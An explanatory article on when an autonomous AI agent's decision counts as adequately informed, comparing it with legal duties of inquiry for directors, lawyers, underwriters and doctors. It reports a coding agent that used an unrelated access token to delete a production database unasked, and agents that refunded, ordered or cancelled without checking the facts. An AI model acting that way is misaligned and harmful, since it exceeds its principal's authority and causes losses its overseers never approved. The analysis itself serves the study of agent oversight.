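# What counts as an adequately informed decision by an autonomous AI agent

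## What does it mean for an AI agent's decision to be adequately informed?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only gives answers. It can make purchases, issue refunds, delete files, send messages and schedule meetings for a principal, the person or organization it acts for. An agent can have permission to act and stay within every limit its principal has set, yet still rely on information that is incomplete, wrong or out of date. Courts have long dealt with much the same problem, whether someone had enough information before acting, in cases about company directors, professionals and public officials.

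*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts language models, which were "copilots" that produced content on request, with agents, which are "autopilots" that pursue a goal with only limited human oversight. A current consumer example is OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month; before that, they came with a $100 plan (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

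The user's approval in that example gives the agent permission but not the facts, such as whether the cheaper television is the same model or whether the policy covers a purchase of that age. The same is true of payment approvals. Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explains that users review the items, see the total, choose a card and approve with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time. If they review less, the decision will depend more on what the agent found out for itself.

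Besides the principal, an agent usually has a deployer, the organization that puts it to work and sets its permissions and data sources, and a developer, the company that builds the model or the agent product. A manufacturer that runs its own purchasing agent is both principal and deployer. Payments, deletions and sent messages need more scrutiny than reading a web page because they change something outside the agent. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls such acts consequential actions. An inquiry is any step taken to learn something before a consequential action, such as a lookup, a test or a question to a person.

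### Permission, information and outcome

A review of an agent's action can ask three separate questions: whether the principal authorized it, whether the agent had adequate information, and whether it turned out well. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the other two, though people tend to conflate them.

Authorization means what the principal has allowed, which can be much less than what the agent's credentials permit. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. A coding agent had trouble with its credentials, found a cloud access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the storage that held the production database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

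Whether a decision was well informed is a separate question from whether it was authorized or successful. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a principal who tells a human assistant to send a document by overnight mail for no more than $100. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. An assistant with reason to doubt the postal service can choose the $95 carrier and stay within the authorization, while one who spends $150 has probably exceeded it. If we extend their example to include outcomes, the assistant might compare the services sensibly and pick the $95 carrier, only for a storm to ground the plane. That decision was authorized and well informed, but it failed. If the assistant instead makes the same careful comparison, pays $150 for the most reliable service, and the document arrives early, the decision was well informed and successful but unauthorized.

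The combination that is hardest to notice is an authorized act that succeeds on no adequate basis. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that must refund a duplicate charge. It uses the right tool, picks the right charge, enters the right amount and receives a success message. But at no point did it check that the charge was a duplicate, or that the refund conditions held. The customer is content and the books balance, so a review that looks only at the end state will find nothing wrong. (Even the end state takes some checking. *AgentEval* (2026) opens with a refund agent that reports success and lists what that report leaves open, including whether the money moved exactly once and whether only the authorized order changed.)

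A human's approval does not make an agent's decision adequately informed. In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that had never been on his shopping list. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reproduces the exchange that followed, in which the agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart that Smith checked out, and that it could find no note explaining the number. If Smith did check out the cart, he gave a form of permission, but nothing the agent had observed supported ordering the eggs.

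The two questions are separate but related, because poor information can undermine permission. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that a human agent's legal authority depends partly on what the agent could reasonably have believed when acting. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. The agent's search shows one reservation but reports two matches. If the agent cancels the reservation it sees, it may cancel a stranger's flight, which the user never asked for. Under an American restatement of agency law that Zhao and colleagues cite, an agent who should realize that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways ordinarily has no authority to act on it. In their tests on tasks of this type, 23 of 36 earlier AI agents acted on the visible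 record in more than half of their runs. The newest Claude and GPT models they tested opened the second record and then never acted.

In a companion case, a user asks an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. An agent that deletes the folder follows the instruction but ignores evidence against the reason the user gave for it. The decision is badly informed even if the item turns out to be worthless.

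### What "adequately informed" requires

Lin and colleagues define a set of requirements, R(*a*), for each consequential action *a*. These are the facts that must hold for the action to be right, such as who owns the account, what the amount is, and whether the request is still open. The action counts as supported only if the agent established all of these facts before executing it. If the agent never observed one of them, the action is unsupported even if that fact is true.

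Under the test, an observation also counts as evidence only about the specific item observed. An agent that reads that charge C1 is for $49.99 has learned nothing about charge C2, even if C2 is for the same amount. The test also applies to decisions not to act. An agent that refuses a refund without looking into the request has made an uninformed decision, so Lin and colleagues ask for "investigated non-action", in which the agent completes the relevant inquiry, finds the reason not to proceed, and stops.

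Zhao and colleagues propose a somewhat more permissive standard. An agent may act once each claim the action relies on meets one of three conditions: the agent's observations show it to be true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The last condition matters because a calendar entry based on a guess does little harm if the agent flags it at once, whereas a wire transfer based on a guess may be impossible to reverse.

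Neither test examines the model's internal workings. Lin and colleagues state that a log shows what information was available and what the agent did, but not what the model internally relied on. Courts face a similar problem with people, since a manager who received a report may never have opened it.

Both tests also take the list of relevant facts as given, but outside a benchmark someone has to decide how long that list should be. A decision can be adequately informed without being completely informed, just as a buyer doesn't verify everything about a $20 order. As a working definition, an agent's decision is adequately informed if, before acting, the agent has established current facts about the right object that the action depends on, as far as the stakes justify the time and expense of checking.

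### Negligence and the process standard

In law, negligence is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a loss. The loss is necessary for the claim but does not prove carelessness. A pharmacist who checks the name, drug and dose against the prescription is not negligent if the patient then reacts because of an allergy nobody knew about. A colleague who fills the same prescription from memory and happens to get it right is careless, but the patient has no claim because there was no loss. Human agents owe their principals a similar duty, which Desai and Riedl summarize as the care, competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show, with more expected of those who have special skills.

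Gross negligence is a serious departure from reasonable care, and it is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Definitions vary by jurisdiction, and some come close to requiring recklessness. A pharmacist who misreads a smudged digit may be negligent, but one who hands over an unlabelled bottle without looking at the prescription is probably grossly negligent. The difference matters because some decision-makers are liable only for gross negligence, and because contract terms that limit liability often don't cover it.

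A process standard judges a decision by how it was reached, whatever its result. The best-known example is the business judgment rule, the presumption that keeps courts from second-guessing directors who decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. Agency law has a similar feature. Desai and Riedl note that when a principal grants an agent wide discretion, the agent's reasonable acts bind the principal even if the principal later regrets granting it.

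One reason to judge a decision by its process is that results depend partly on luck. Suppose careful and careless buyers each place 100 orders, and 5 of the careful buyers' orders and 15 of the careless buyers' orders go wrong. Careless buyers placed 85 of the 180 orders that went well, or 47%, so a good result is almost no evidence of care. A bad result is better evidence of carelessness, since careless buyers placed 15 of the 20 failed orders, but if every failure were punished, a quarter of the punishments would still fall on careful buyers.

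A rule that directs attention to what was known at the time of a decision also partly protects against hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, it seems to have been easy to foresee. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a legal setting in 1995. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that the city had declined and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About a quarter of the first group would have taken the precaution, but more than half of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. Courts see the cases that went wrong, so they nearly always judge from the second group's position.

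There are fair objections to judging decisions by their process. The process can become a ritual, with lookups that nobody uses and files kept only to show a judge. A process standard also means that people harmed by a careful decision-maker bear the loss themselves, which is why the law does not use one everywhere. A seller who promised delivery by Friday and misses the date has broken the contract, however hard they tried to meet it. Finally, the argument that results depend on luck is weaker for software than for people, because an agent may place thousands of orders in the same way. Although a single result is weak evidence about a single decision, a failure rate of 15% is easy to tell from one of 5% over a thousand orders, so results in bulk are good evidence about an agent's procedure.

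### The agent's conduct and the legal duty

Nobody can sue an AI agent, which has no legal personality and owns nothing. The threat of penalties, which Desai and Riedl identify as agency law's main means of discipline, does not deter it. Calling an agent negligent therefore means only that its conduct fell short of what a reasonable person would have done in its place. It does not establish which person or company, if any, had a legal duty to prevent the shortfall.

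Companies have tried to merge the two. After an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument. Brinsa reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has likewise refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

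Distinguishing conduct from duty also helps to locate the fault. If a retailer gives its refund agent no way to look up earlier refunds, the agent cannot tell whether a claim is a repeat, and the failure of care may lie in the set-up rather than in the agent's conduct. Agency law, contract and liability rules determine who finally pays.

### A purchasing example

A manufacturer lets an AI agent order up to $50,000 of parts without approval. The agent orders $20,000 of parts using a stored specification that is nine days old. The specification has since changed, and the company loses $8,000.

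## How do courts decide whether company directors informed themselves?

Suppose the manufacturer's directors had approved that parts order themselves, and a shareholder sued them over the $8,000 loss. A court in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, would first ask what the directors had found out before they decided, not how the decision turned out. The business judgment rule protects directors even if their decision "later turns out to have been unwise", in the words of the State of Delaware's public summary, but they lose that protection if they failed to inform themselves.

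The leading case on how much directors must know is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court* (Thompson, 2025) describes it as one of six rulings between 1983 and 1986 through which the court changed the state's company law. The opinion sets out the facts in unusual detail, so a reader can see what the directors did not know and how they could have found out.

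### The sale of Trans Union

Trans Union leased railcars. It generated plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use all its tax credits. In the summer of 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was approaching the company's mandatory retirement age of 65, was looking for a permanent solution. One option was to sell Trans Union to a company with a large taxable income.

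The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had roughly calculated what price a leveraged buyout could support. In such a deal, a buyer borrows most of the price and repays it from the acquired company's cash flow. Romans found that a buyer could finance $50 a share very easily and $60 only with great difficulty. Van Gorkom remarked that he would take $55 for his own 75,000 shares. He then told the company's controller to assume a price of $55 a share, or $690 million, of which the buyer would put up $200 million, and to work out whether the company's cash flow and the sale of some weaker divisions could repay the rest within five years. They would leave $50 million to $80 million unpaid. The $55 was based on what a buyer could borrow, and no one had calculated what Trans Union was worth.

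On September 13, Van Gorkom took the price and the financing plan to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker was interested within two days and soon insisted on an answer by the evening of Sunday, September 21. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. An hour before the meeting, he told his senior managers about the deal, and nearly all of them opposed it. Romans said the price was too low.

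Nine of the ten directors attended. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes, describing a merger agreement he had not read. Copies arrived too late to study. He did not mention that he had proposed the $55 himself, or how he had arrived at it. The directors had no written summary and no valuation, and Van Gorkom had not invited the company's investment bank. Romans told them that $55 was "in the range of a fair price", though at the beginning of the range, and nobody asked him why. After about two hours the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, before he or any other director had read it.

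The price was not obviously bad. It was 48% above the last closing price, and holders of 69.9% of the shares voted in favor the following February. The trial judge found for the directors, partly because they had considered the offer three times over four months. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment by three votes to two.

### What the majority required

The majority's test required directors to inform themselves, before making a decision, "of all material information reasonably available to them". Courts presume that directors did so, and a challenger must show gross negligence to overcome that presumption. The majority found gross negligence here because the directors did not know where the price had come from, had no information on the value of the company as a whole, and took only two hours to agree to the sale when there was no emergency.

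Much of the opinion examines why the directors thought they knew enough. They relied heavily on the premium over the market price. The premium was weak evidence that the price was fair, because several of them believed the market had undervalued Trans Union for years, and because a share price measures the value of a small stake, whereas Pritzker was buying control. The directors also said that rival bidders would have 90 days to come forward and test the price. But by Van Gorkom's own account, the agreement barred the company from seeking rival bids or giving bidders any unpublished information. The majority agreed with the lawyer's advice that the law did not require a fairness opinion (an investment bank's letter stating that a price is financially fair), but the directors still needed adequate information about value, from inside the company or outside it.

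The majority concluded that the missing information was reasonably available because the directors could have obtained it by asking a few questions. Romans was in the room. If a director had asked about his study, he would presumably have explained that it was preliminary and tested whether a buyer could finance the deal, not what the shares were worth. He would presumably also have reported that senior managers thought the offer inadequate. By the majority's count, the board had 36 hours left, enough time to pause the meeting, ask Romans for more work or telephone the bank.

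The directors also argued that the court should consider what they learned later. In January 1981, after shareholders had sued, the board reviewed the whole history, including the origin of the $55, and voted for the merger again. The majority accepted that a board can sometimes cure an uninformed decision by reconsidering it in time. But by then this board had bound the company to a contract it could not leave without a serious risk that Pritzker would sue. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents that disclose a doubt only after acting.

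The shareholders never claimed that $55 was a grossly inadequate price, and the majority held that the adequacy of the price had no bearing on whether the directors had informed themselves. The price mattered only for damages. The directors would owe the amount by which the fair value of the shares on September 20 exceeded $55, so they would owe nothing for a careless sale at a fair price. The parties settled for about $23.5 million. According to Gallagher's *New Protection for Corporate Officers*, the directors did not personally pay all of it, thanks to the acquirer's generosity.

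### The dissenters' case

Justice McNeilly dissented, writing that the majority opinion "reads like an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury". He accepted the legal test and objected only to how the majority had applied it. He thought these directors knew the company well enough to make an informed decision about its sale on the spot. The five who worked there had a combined 116 years at the company. The five outsiders had a combined 78 years as chief executives, and one had taken part in more than 30 takeovers. In July the board had reviewed a five-year forecast, and in August it had received a detailed study of every subsidiary, which the Boston Consulting Group had spent 18 months preparing. Justice Christie also dissented.

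McNeilly also argued that the market had confirmed the price. The board eventually hired an investment bank to look for better offers, and the bank contacted about 150 companies without finding a firm bid above $55. The majority answered that a General Electric subsidiary had been prepared to offer $2 to $5 more per share but needed another 60 to 90 days, and Pritzker refused to postpone the shareholder vote. A different bidder offered $60 in December but withdrew within hours.

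The disagreement is largely about whether general knowledge of a business can replace facts about a particular transaction. McNeilly was right that experienced directors need less briefing, and the majority itself observed that insiders are often better placed than outside bankers to gather the relevant information. Yet nobody at the meeting had mentioned the forecast or the consultants' study, and neither was a valuation. More importantly, the directors could not have learned from their experience in railcar leasing that the chairman had suggested the price, or that he had based it on a financing calculation. Similarly, an AI agent that knows a great deal about industrial parts still needs to read the current specification.

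### Material, available, and a matter of process

The phrase "all material information reasonably available" can be read as requiring directors to know nearly everything, and Disney shareholders argued for something close to that reading in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000). Disney had hired Michael Ovitz, a prominent Hollywood talent broker, as its president in 1995. His contract promised him a large payout if the company ended his employment early through no fault of his own. He left after about 14 months with a package that the shareholders valued at more than $140 million, about $39 million of it in cash and the rest in stock options. The board had taken advice from a pay expert, Graef Crystal, but apparently nobody had added up what an early exit would cost, and Crystal later said he wished he had made a spreadsheet.

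The trial judge had said that directors need only be "reasonably informed", and the shareholders argued that this standard was too lax. The Supreme Court replied that a board must consider the material facts that are reasonably available, but can leave aside facts that are immaterial or "out of the Board's reasonable reach". A fact is material if it is relevant and important enough to matter to the directors' decision.

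On the facts alleged, the cost of an early exit met both conditions. It was material because the sum was so large, and it was available because anyone with the contract could have calculated it. The complaint still failed because the directors had relied on an expert. Such reliance is a defense under certain conditions, and Crystal's later regrets were not enough to defeat it. A challenger must therefore show both that the directors missed an important fact within their reach and that missing it was grossly negligent.

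The shareholders also argued that approving such a generous contract showed a lack of "substantive" care. The court called that concept foreign to the business judgment rule. It wrote that "due care in the decisionmaking context is process due care only" and that irrationality is the only limit on the content of a decision. According to the opinion's summary, quoted by the law firm Simpson Thacher, courts stop deferring to directors when they have a conflict of interest, act in bad faith, have no rational business purpose, or follow a grossly negligent process, which includes failing to consider the material facts available.

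In practice, process and substance are harder to separate than this suggests, because a judge cannot decide whether a fact was material without some view of what was important to the decision. If the severance payment had been trivial for a company like Disney, failing to calculate it would not have been a fault in the process. So even a court that declines to judge the decision must judge which facts mattered to it, and must do so already knowing the outcome.

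The court let the Disney shareholders rewrite their complaint, and the case eventually went to a 37-day trial. The trial judge concluded that the directors had not breached their duties, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2006.

### Why careless directors seldom pay

*Van Gorkom* alarmed American company directors. The directors in the case had acted in good faith and gained nothing improper from the sale, but their lawyer told the court that nine of them faced claims for more than $100 million. According to Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, the price of directors' liability insurance soared afterwards. By 1986, Delaware had enacted section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law.

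The Delaware Code's *Contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) allows a company to put a clause in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document, that limits or removes directors' liability to the company and its shareholders for damages. Lawyers call this exculpation. There are exceptions for disloyalty, acts in bad faith, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends and share purchases, and transactions from which the director drew an improper personal benefit. The exceptions do not include carelessness or gross negligence. Most public companies have adopted such a clause.

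A board whose company has an exculpation clause would still breach its duty to inform itself if it repeated the events of September 20. A shareholder could ask a court to block the deal before it closed, but one who sued afterwards and could show only carelessness would get no damages from the directors. Since August 2022 companies have been able to extend similar protection to senior officers, as National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* explains. Officers' protection is narrower because the company itself can still claim damages from them.

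The law's requirements for directors are therefore a poor guide to what will happen to them if they fall short. This was true even before exculpation, because directors are supposed to take reasonable care but courts find them liable only for gross negligence. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* notes that the standard courts use to review directors is always more forgiving than the standard of conduct. According to *The Duty of Care*, *Van Gorkom* is the only case in which Delaware courts have imposed damages on disinterested directors for carelessness, and they would be unlikely to do so on the same facts today, even without an exculpation clause.

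The gap has a reasonable justification. Directors receive only a small part of the profit when a bold decision works. If they had to bear the whole loss when one fails, they would turn down risks that shareholders would want them to take, since shareholders can spread their money across many companies. But shareholders also bear the losses from careless decisions. In *Brehm* the court told unhappy shareholders that they could vote the directors out or sell their shares, but neither recovers the money they lost.

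### Who decides how much information is enough?

Legislatures elsewhere have enacted their own versions of the rule. Many US states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template drafted by a committee of the American Bar Association. Section 180(2) of Australia's Corporations Act covers directors and other officers, and section 93 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act covers members of the management board, the executives who run the company.

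| Law | How much information is enough | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware case law | All material information reasonably available; a shortfall counts only if grossly negligent | The challenger |
| US Model Act | As much as the director reasonably believed appropriate in the circumstances | The challenger |
| Australia, section 180(2) | As much as the director reasonably believed appropriate | The director |
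| Germany, section 93 | A basis the manager could reasonably take to be adequate | The manager |

Under the Delaware test, a court decides which facts were material and available, and faults directors only if they were grossly negligent in failing to consider them. Under the Model Act and the Australian section, a court instead asks whether the director's own view of how much to find out was reasonable. German law also protects managers who make a reasonable assumption, but they must have assumed that their information was adequate. Managers who act on information they know is inadequate, because finding out more seemed like too much trouble, therefore cannot satisfy the German section.

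In a 2009 case over the collapse of the telephone company One.Tel, an Australian judge said that whether a director's belief is reasonable depends on the importance of the decision, the time available, the cost of getting more information, the director's confidence in the people who looked into the matter, and the other demands on the board. German courts moved more slowly toward a similar approach. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice said that company managers must exhaust all available sources of information, which critics thought impossible. In a 2016 case about the bank HSH Nordbank, the court accepted a factual basis that was adequate given the time available and the costs and benefits of finding out more.

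The four tests probably give the same answer for most decisions. Suppose a board has until Friday to accept an offer for a subsidiary. Its finance staff can estimate the subsidiary's value by Wednesday, while an outside valuation would cost $400,000 and take six weeks. A board that relies on the estimate should be safe under all four tests, even if the price later looks low. If the head of finance already had a full valuation on file and no director asked about it, the board would be in difficulty under all four, although in Delaware the challenger would still have to show that not asking was grossly negligent.

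When records are poor, the burden of proof matters more than the wording of the standard. If nobody can establish what the directors read before they voted, the challenger loses in Delaware, while the manager loses in Germany. Germany and Australia also do not let a company exempt its directors in advance from liability to the company for carelessness, whereas the Model Act allows such exemptions much as Delaware does.

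### Information that never reaches the board

All these tests assume that directors are making a decision. But often a board decides nothing because nobody has told it that there is a problem. Mondaq's *Dow Chemical Decision* distinguishes lawsuits over what a board did, typically in a takeover, from oversight lawsuits over what it failed to notice.

The founding case on oversight is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark was a health care company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its directors had not approved the payments, and shareholders sued them for failing to find out. A Delaware court had held in 1963 that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. Chancellor William Allen, who was deciding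 whether to approve a settlement in *Caremark*, went further. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system that, in their judgment, will bring them timely and accurate information about its business and legal compliance.

This duty of oversight is separate from the duty to be informed about a particular decision, because it applies before there is anything to decide. It is also easy to satisfy, since directors choose the design of the system and are not liable merely because it missed something. Allen thought that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight could make them liable. Here too he focused on process. *Wrongful Omissions by Corporate Directors* (2008) quotes his remark in *Caremark* that review depends on "the good faith or rationality of the process employed" and not on the content of a decision that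 led to a loss.

In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and tied it to good faith. Directors are liable if they knowingly make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Because exculpation clauses do not cover bad faith, directors can owe damages for this failure even when a clause protects them from damages for a grossly negligent decision. In 2019 the court allowed a suit of this kind to go ahead over a listeria outbreak in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries, which had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, even though the company made little besides ice cream and its managers had received a series of alarming test results.

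A retailer whose refund agent cannot look up earlier refunds has much the same problem as a board without a reporting system.

### Did *Van Gorkom* buy better decisions or more paper?

Critics attacked the ruling at once. In 1985, Daniel Fischel, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called it "one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law". He predicted that companies would respond by buying letters from outside advisers before any major transaction, at shareholders' expense and for little benefit to them. Mitchell (2023) makes a similar complaint, arguing that by the end of the twentieth century Delaware law had become "fixated on internal processes rather than discretion and expertise".

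Fairness opinions are the usual example. A bank that writes one often earns most of its fee only if the deal closes, so it has a reason to find the agreed price fair. The bank that looked for rival bidders for Trans Union had a different incentive, because its fee rewarded a higher price. It would have earned about $2.65 million for finding a buyer at $56 a share, on top of $500,000 for its expenses.

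Research on whether fairness opinions help is mixed. In a 2009 study of American mergers, Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song found that 80% of target companies and 37% of acquirers had obtained one. Opinions on the target's side had no visible effect on the deal terms. Acquirers that obtained an opinion paid lower premiums, which suggests some scrutiny, but their share prices did about 2.3% worse when the deal was announced than those of other acquirers. Companies may seek opinions mainly for deals they already doubt, so the study cannot establish whether the opinions made decisions better or worse. The results are consistent with the suspicion that some boards buy opinions as legal cover.

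Defenders of the ruling can point out that the majority explicitly said it did not require such a letter. The Trans Union board lacked the answer to an obvious question, and getting it would have cost nothing. Lynn Stout, a law professor who defended *Van Gorkom* in 2002, argued more broadly that the law can correct a common temptation. Most directors want to do right by the company, she suggested, but they are tempted to skimp on care because it takes time. Once the law has made them spend that time, they have little left to gain from deciding badly. This is plausible for directors who read the reports they ask for, but not for a board that commissions a report just to have it on file. Courts that review only the process will sometimes confuse the two.

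Courts can better judge whether a document informed directors by checking what it contained and when it arrived. In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a judgment of about $76 million against RBC Capital Markets over the sale of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company. RBC, which advised Rural/Metro's board, had given it a fairness opinion and a valuation. The valuation was the first the board had seen, and it arrived only hours before the directors approved the sale. RBC had also altered its analysis to make the price look better while it was seeking fees for financing the buyer. The court applied the stricter test of reasonableness that governs a sale of control and found that the directors had not adequately informed themselves about the company's value. The directors had already settled, and RBC was liable for its part in their breach.

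## What inquiry does the law expect of professionals and public officials?

Courts review directors' decisions leniently, partly because shareholders want directors to take risks. Few people want pilots or lawyers to take similar risks, and the law expects different things of them. Roles differ both in how much a person must find out and in how closely a court will check. Delaware directors, for example, have a demanding duty but face lenient review, so a duty can be less strict in practice than its wording suggests.

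### Lawyers and the check that takes a minute

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in a US federal court certifies that its claims have support, to the best of the lawyer's belief, formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who honestly believes a claim but did nothing to test it does not meet this standard. States have copied the phrase, as in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*.

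Circumstances can excuse a limited inquiry. The committee that drafted the 1983 version of the rule told judges to consider how much time the signer had and whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, and it warned them against judging in hindsight. A lawyer whose client first appears the day before a deadline may investigate less than one who has had the case for six months. The rule also lets a lawyer make an unproven allegation if the lawyer labels it as one that further investigation will probably support. Zhao and colleagues would give similar leeway to AI agents that disclose a doubt in time.

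Courts are much less forgiving when someone skips a quick check. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides v. Chromatic Comm. Enterprises* (1991) concerned a publisher that had planted errors in its trade directories to catch anyone who copied them. It asked a court for an urgent order against a competitor, swearing that ten of the errors had turned up in the competitor's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the listed businesses and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. The publisher argued that it had acted in good faith and that only lawyers had to meet an objective standard. Five of the nine justices disagreed, and the publisher had to pay nearly $14,000. LexPlug's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* notes that what counts as reasonable can still differ between a client and a lawyer.

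In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a family sued over a hoverboard that they said had set fire to their house. Their lawyers filed a motion citing nine cases, eight of which did not exist. Rudwin Ayala, who drafted it, had asked his firm's in-house AI tool to add case law and had not looked the cases up. Two other lawyers had allowed their signatures to be added without reading the motion. A federal judge in Wyoming fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined the other two $1,000 each, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to inquire. Anyone who had searched for the eight cases would have found nothing, so the judge did not have to decide how thorough legal research should be. The researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued hundreds of similar decisions around the world.

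### Underwriters who asked good questions

An underwriter is a bank that helps a company sell new securities to investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, underwriters are liable for false statements in the company's offering documents unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statements. Lawyers call this the due diligence defense. In Delaware, by contrast, the person suing a director has the burden of proof.

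The leading case is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968), from a federal district court in New York. BarChris built bowling alleys and was always short of cash because its customers paid over several years. In May 1961 it sold debentures, a type of bond, to the public. It filed for bankruptcy 17 months later, and the buyers sued over errors in the prospectus.

Coleman, a partner at the lead underwriter Drexel, and Ballard, the underwriters' lawyer, went through drafts of the prospectus with BarChris and asked sensible questions. Ballard insisted that the figure for unfilled orders be "hard and fast" and not "puffy". They asked whether BarChris might have to take back alleys from customers who could not pay, and whether it built alleys that nobody had ordered. Kircher, the company's treasurer, reassured them each time. Ballard then sent a junior lawyer to examine the records, who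 spent one day there, mostly reading board minutes, and opened no accounting records. The only "major contract" he could remember seeing was an insurance policy. He found that nobody had written up the minutes of some executive committee meetings, but Ballard accepted Kircher's word that the meetings had been routine.

Judge McLean held that this was not a reasonable investigation. BarChris kept a schedule of late-paying customers, and its letters from the finance company that bought its customers' debts would have shown how serious the problem was, but Ballard asked for neither. His firm told the underwriters in writing that it had not verified what the company had supplied.

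The underwriters argued that they should be able to trust a company's officers because directors may do so. McLean answered that an underwriter does not appoint the officers and is in a sense their adversary, because they want it to sell their securities and may distort the facts. He added that the underwriters' liability would not benefit investors if underwriters could just repeat what management told them. He declined to say how much checking is enough in general, but he let the underwriters rely on the audited figures for 1960. A later ruling over WorldCom denied that protection to underwriters who had ignored red flags.

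### Tugs without working radios

Professionals often defend themselves by showing that they did what others in their field do. Business Law Today, for instance, treats the standard processes underwriters followed as essential to judging whether they acted reasonably. Common practice is decent evidence of care because people who do a job every day tend to know which checks are worth making, though a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful check.

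That happened in *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on March 8 in fair weather. The wind rose to a gale the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a forecast on the morning of March 8 and a worse one that evening. The morning forecast alone led four other tows to take shelter. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received neither forecast, because the only radios on board belonged to the masters and did not work.

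The tugs' owner pointed out that few companies supplied radios. The trial judge had thought their use almost universal, according to Casebriefsco's *The T.J. Hooper*, but the appeals court found that only one line supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable. In his opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A reliable set cost little, and the masters had no other way to learn what weather was coming. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a forecast like the evening one.

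Hand did not need to go so far, because by his own account there was no custom about radios to overrule. Some tugs had them and others did not. The case is also more about equipment than seamanship. The court found no fault with how the masters handled the tugs after passing the breakwater, but it faulted the owner for sending the tugs to sea without a way to get the forecast.

### Doctors and professional opinion

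Judges defer to custom more in medicine than in most fields. The English rule comes from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a patient with depression, broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy that his doctor gave without muscle relaxants. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use them. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

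Taken literally, this would let a profession set its own standard. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, qualified the rule in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called her. The hospital admitted that she should have come. But only a tube in his airway would have saved him, and she said she would not have inserted one. Experts disagreed about whether leaving the tube out would have been careless. The Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, but expected this to be rare. The claim failed because they found that the hospital's experts had sensible reasons, since the procedure is risky for a small child.

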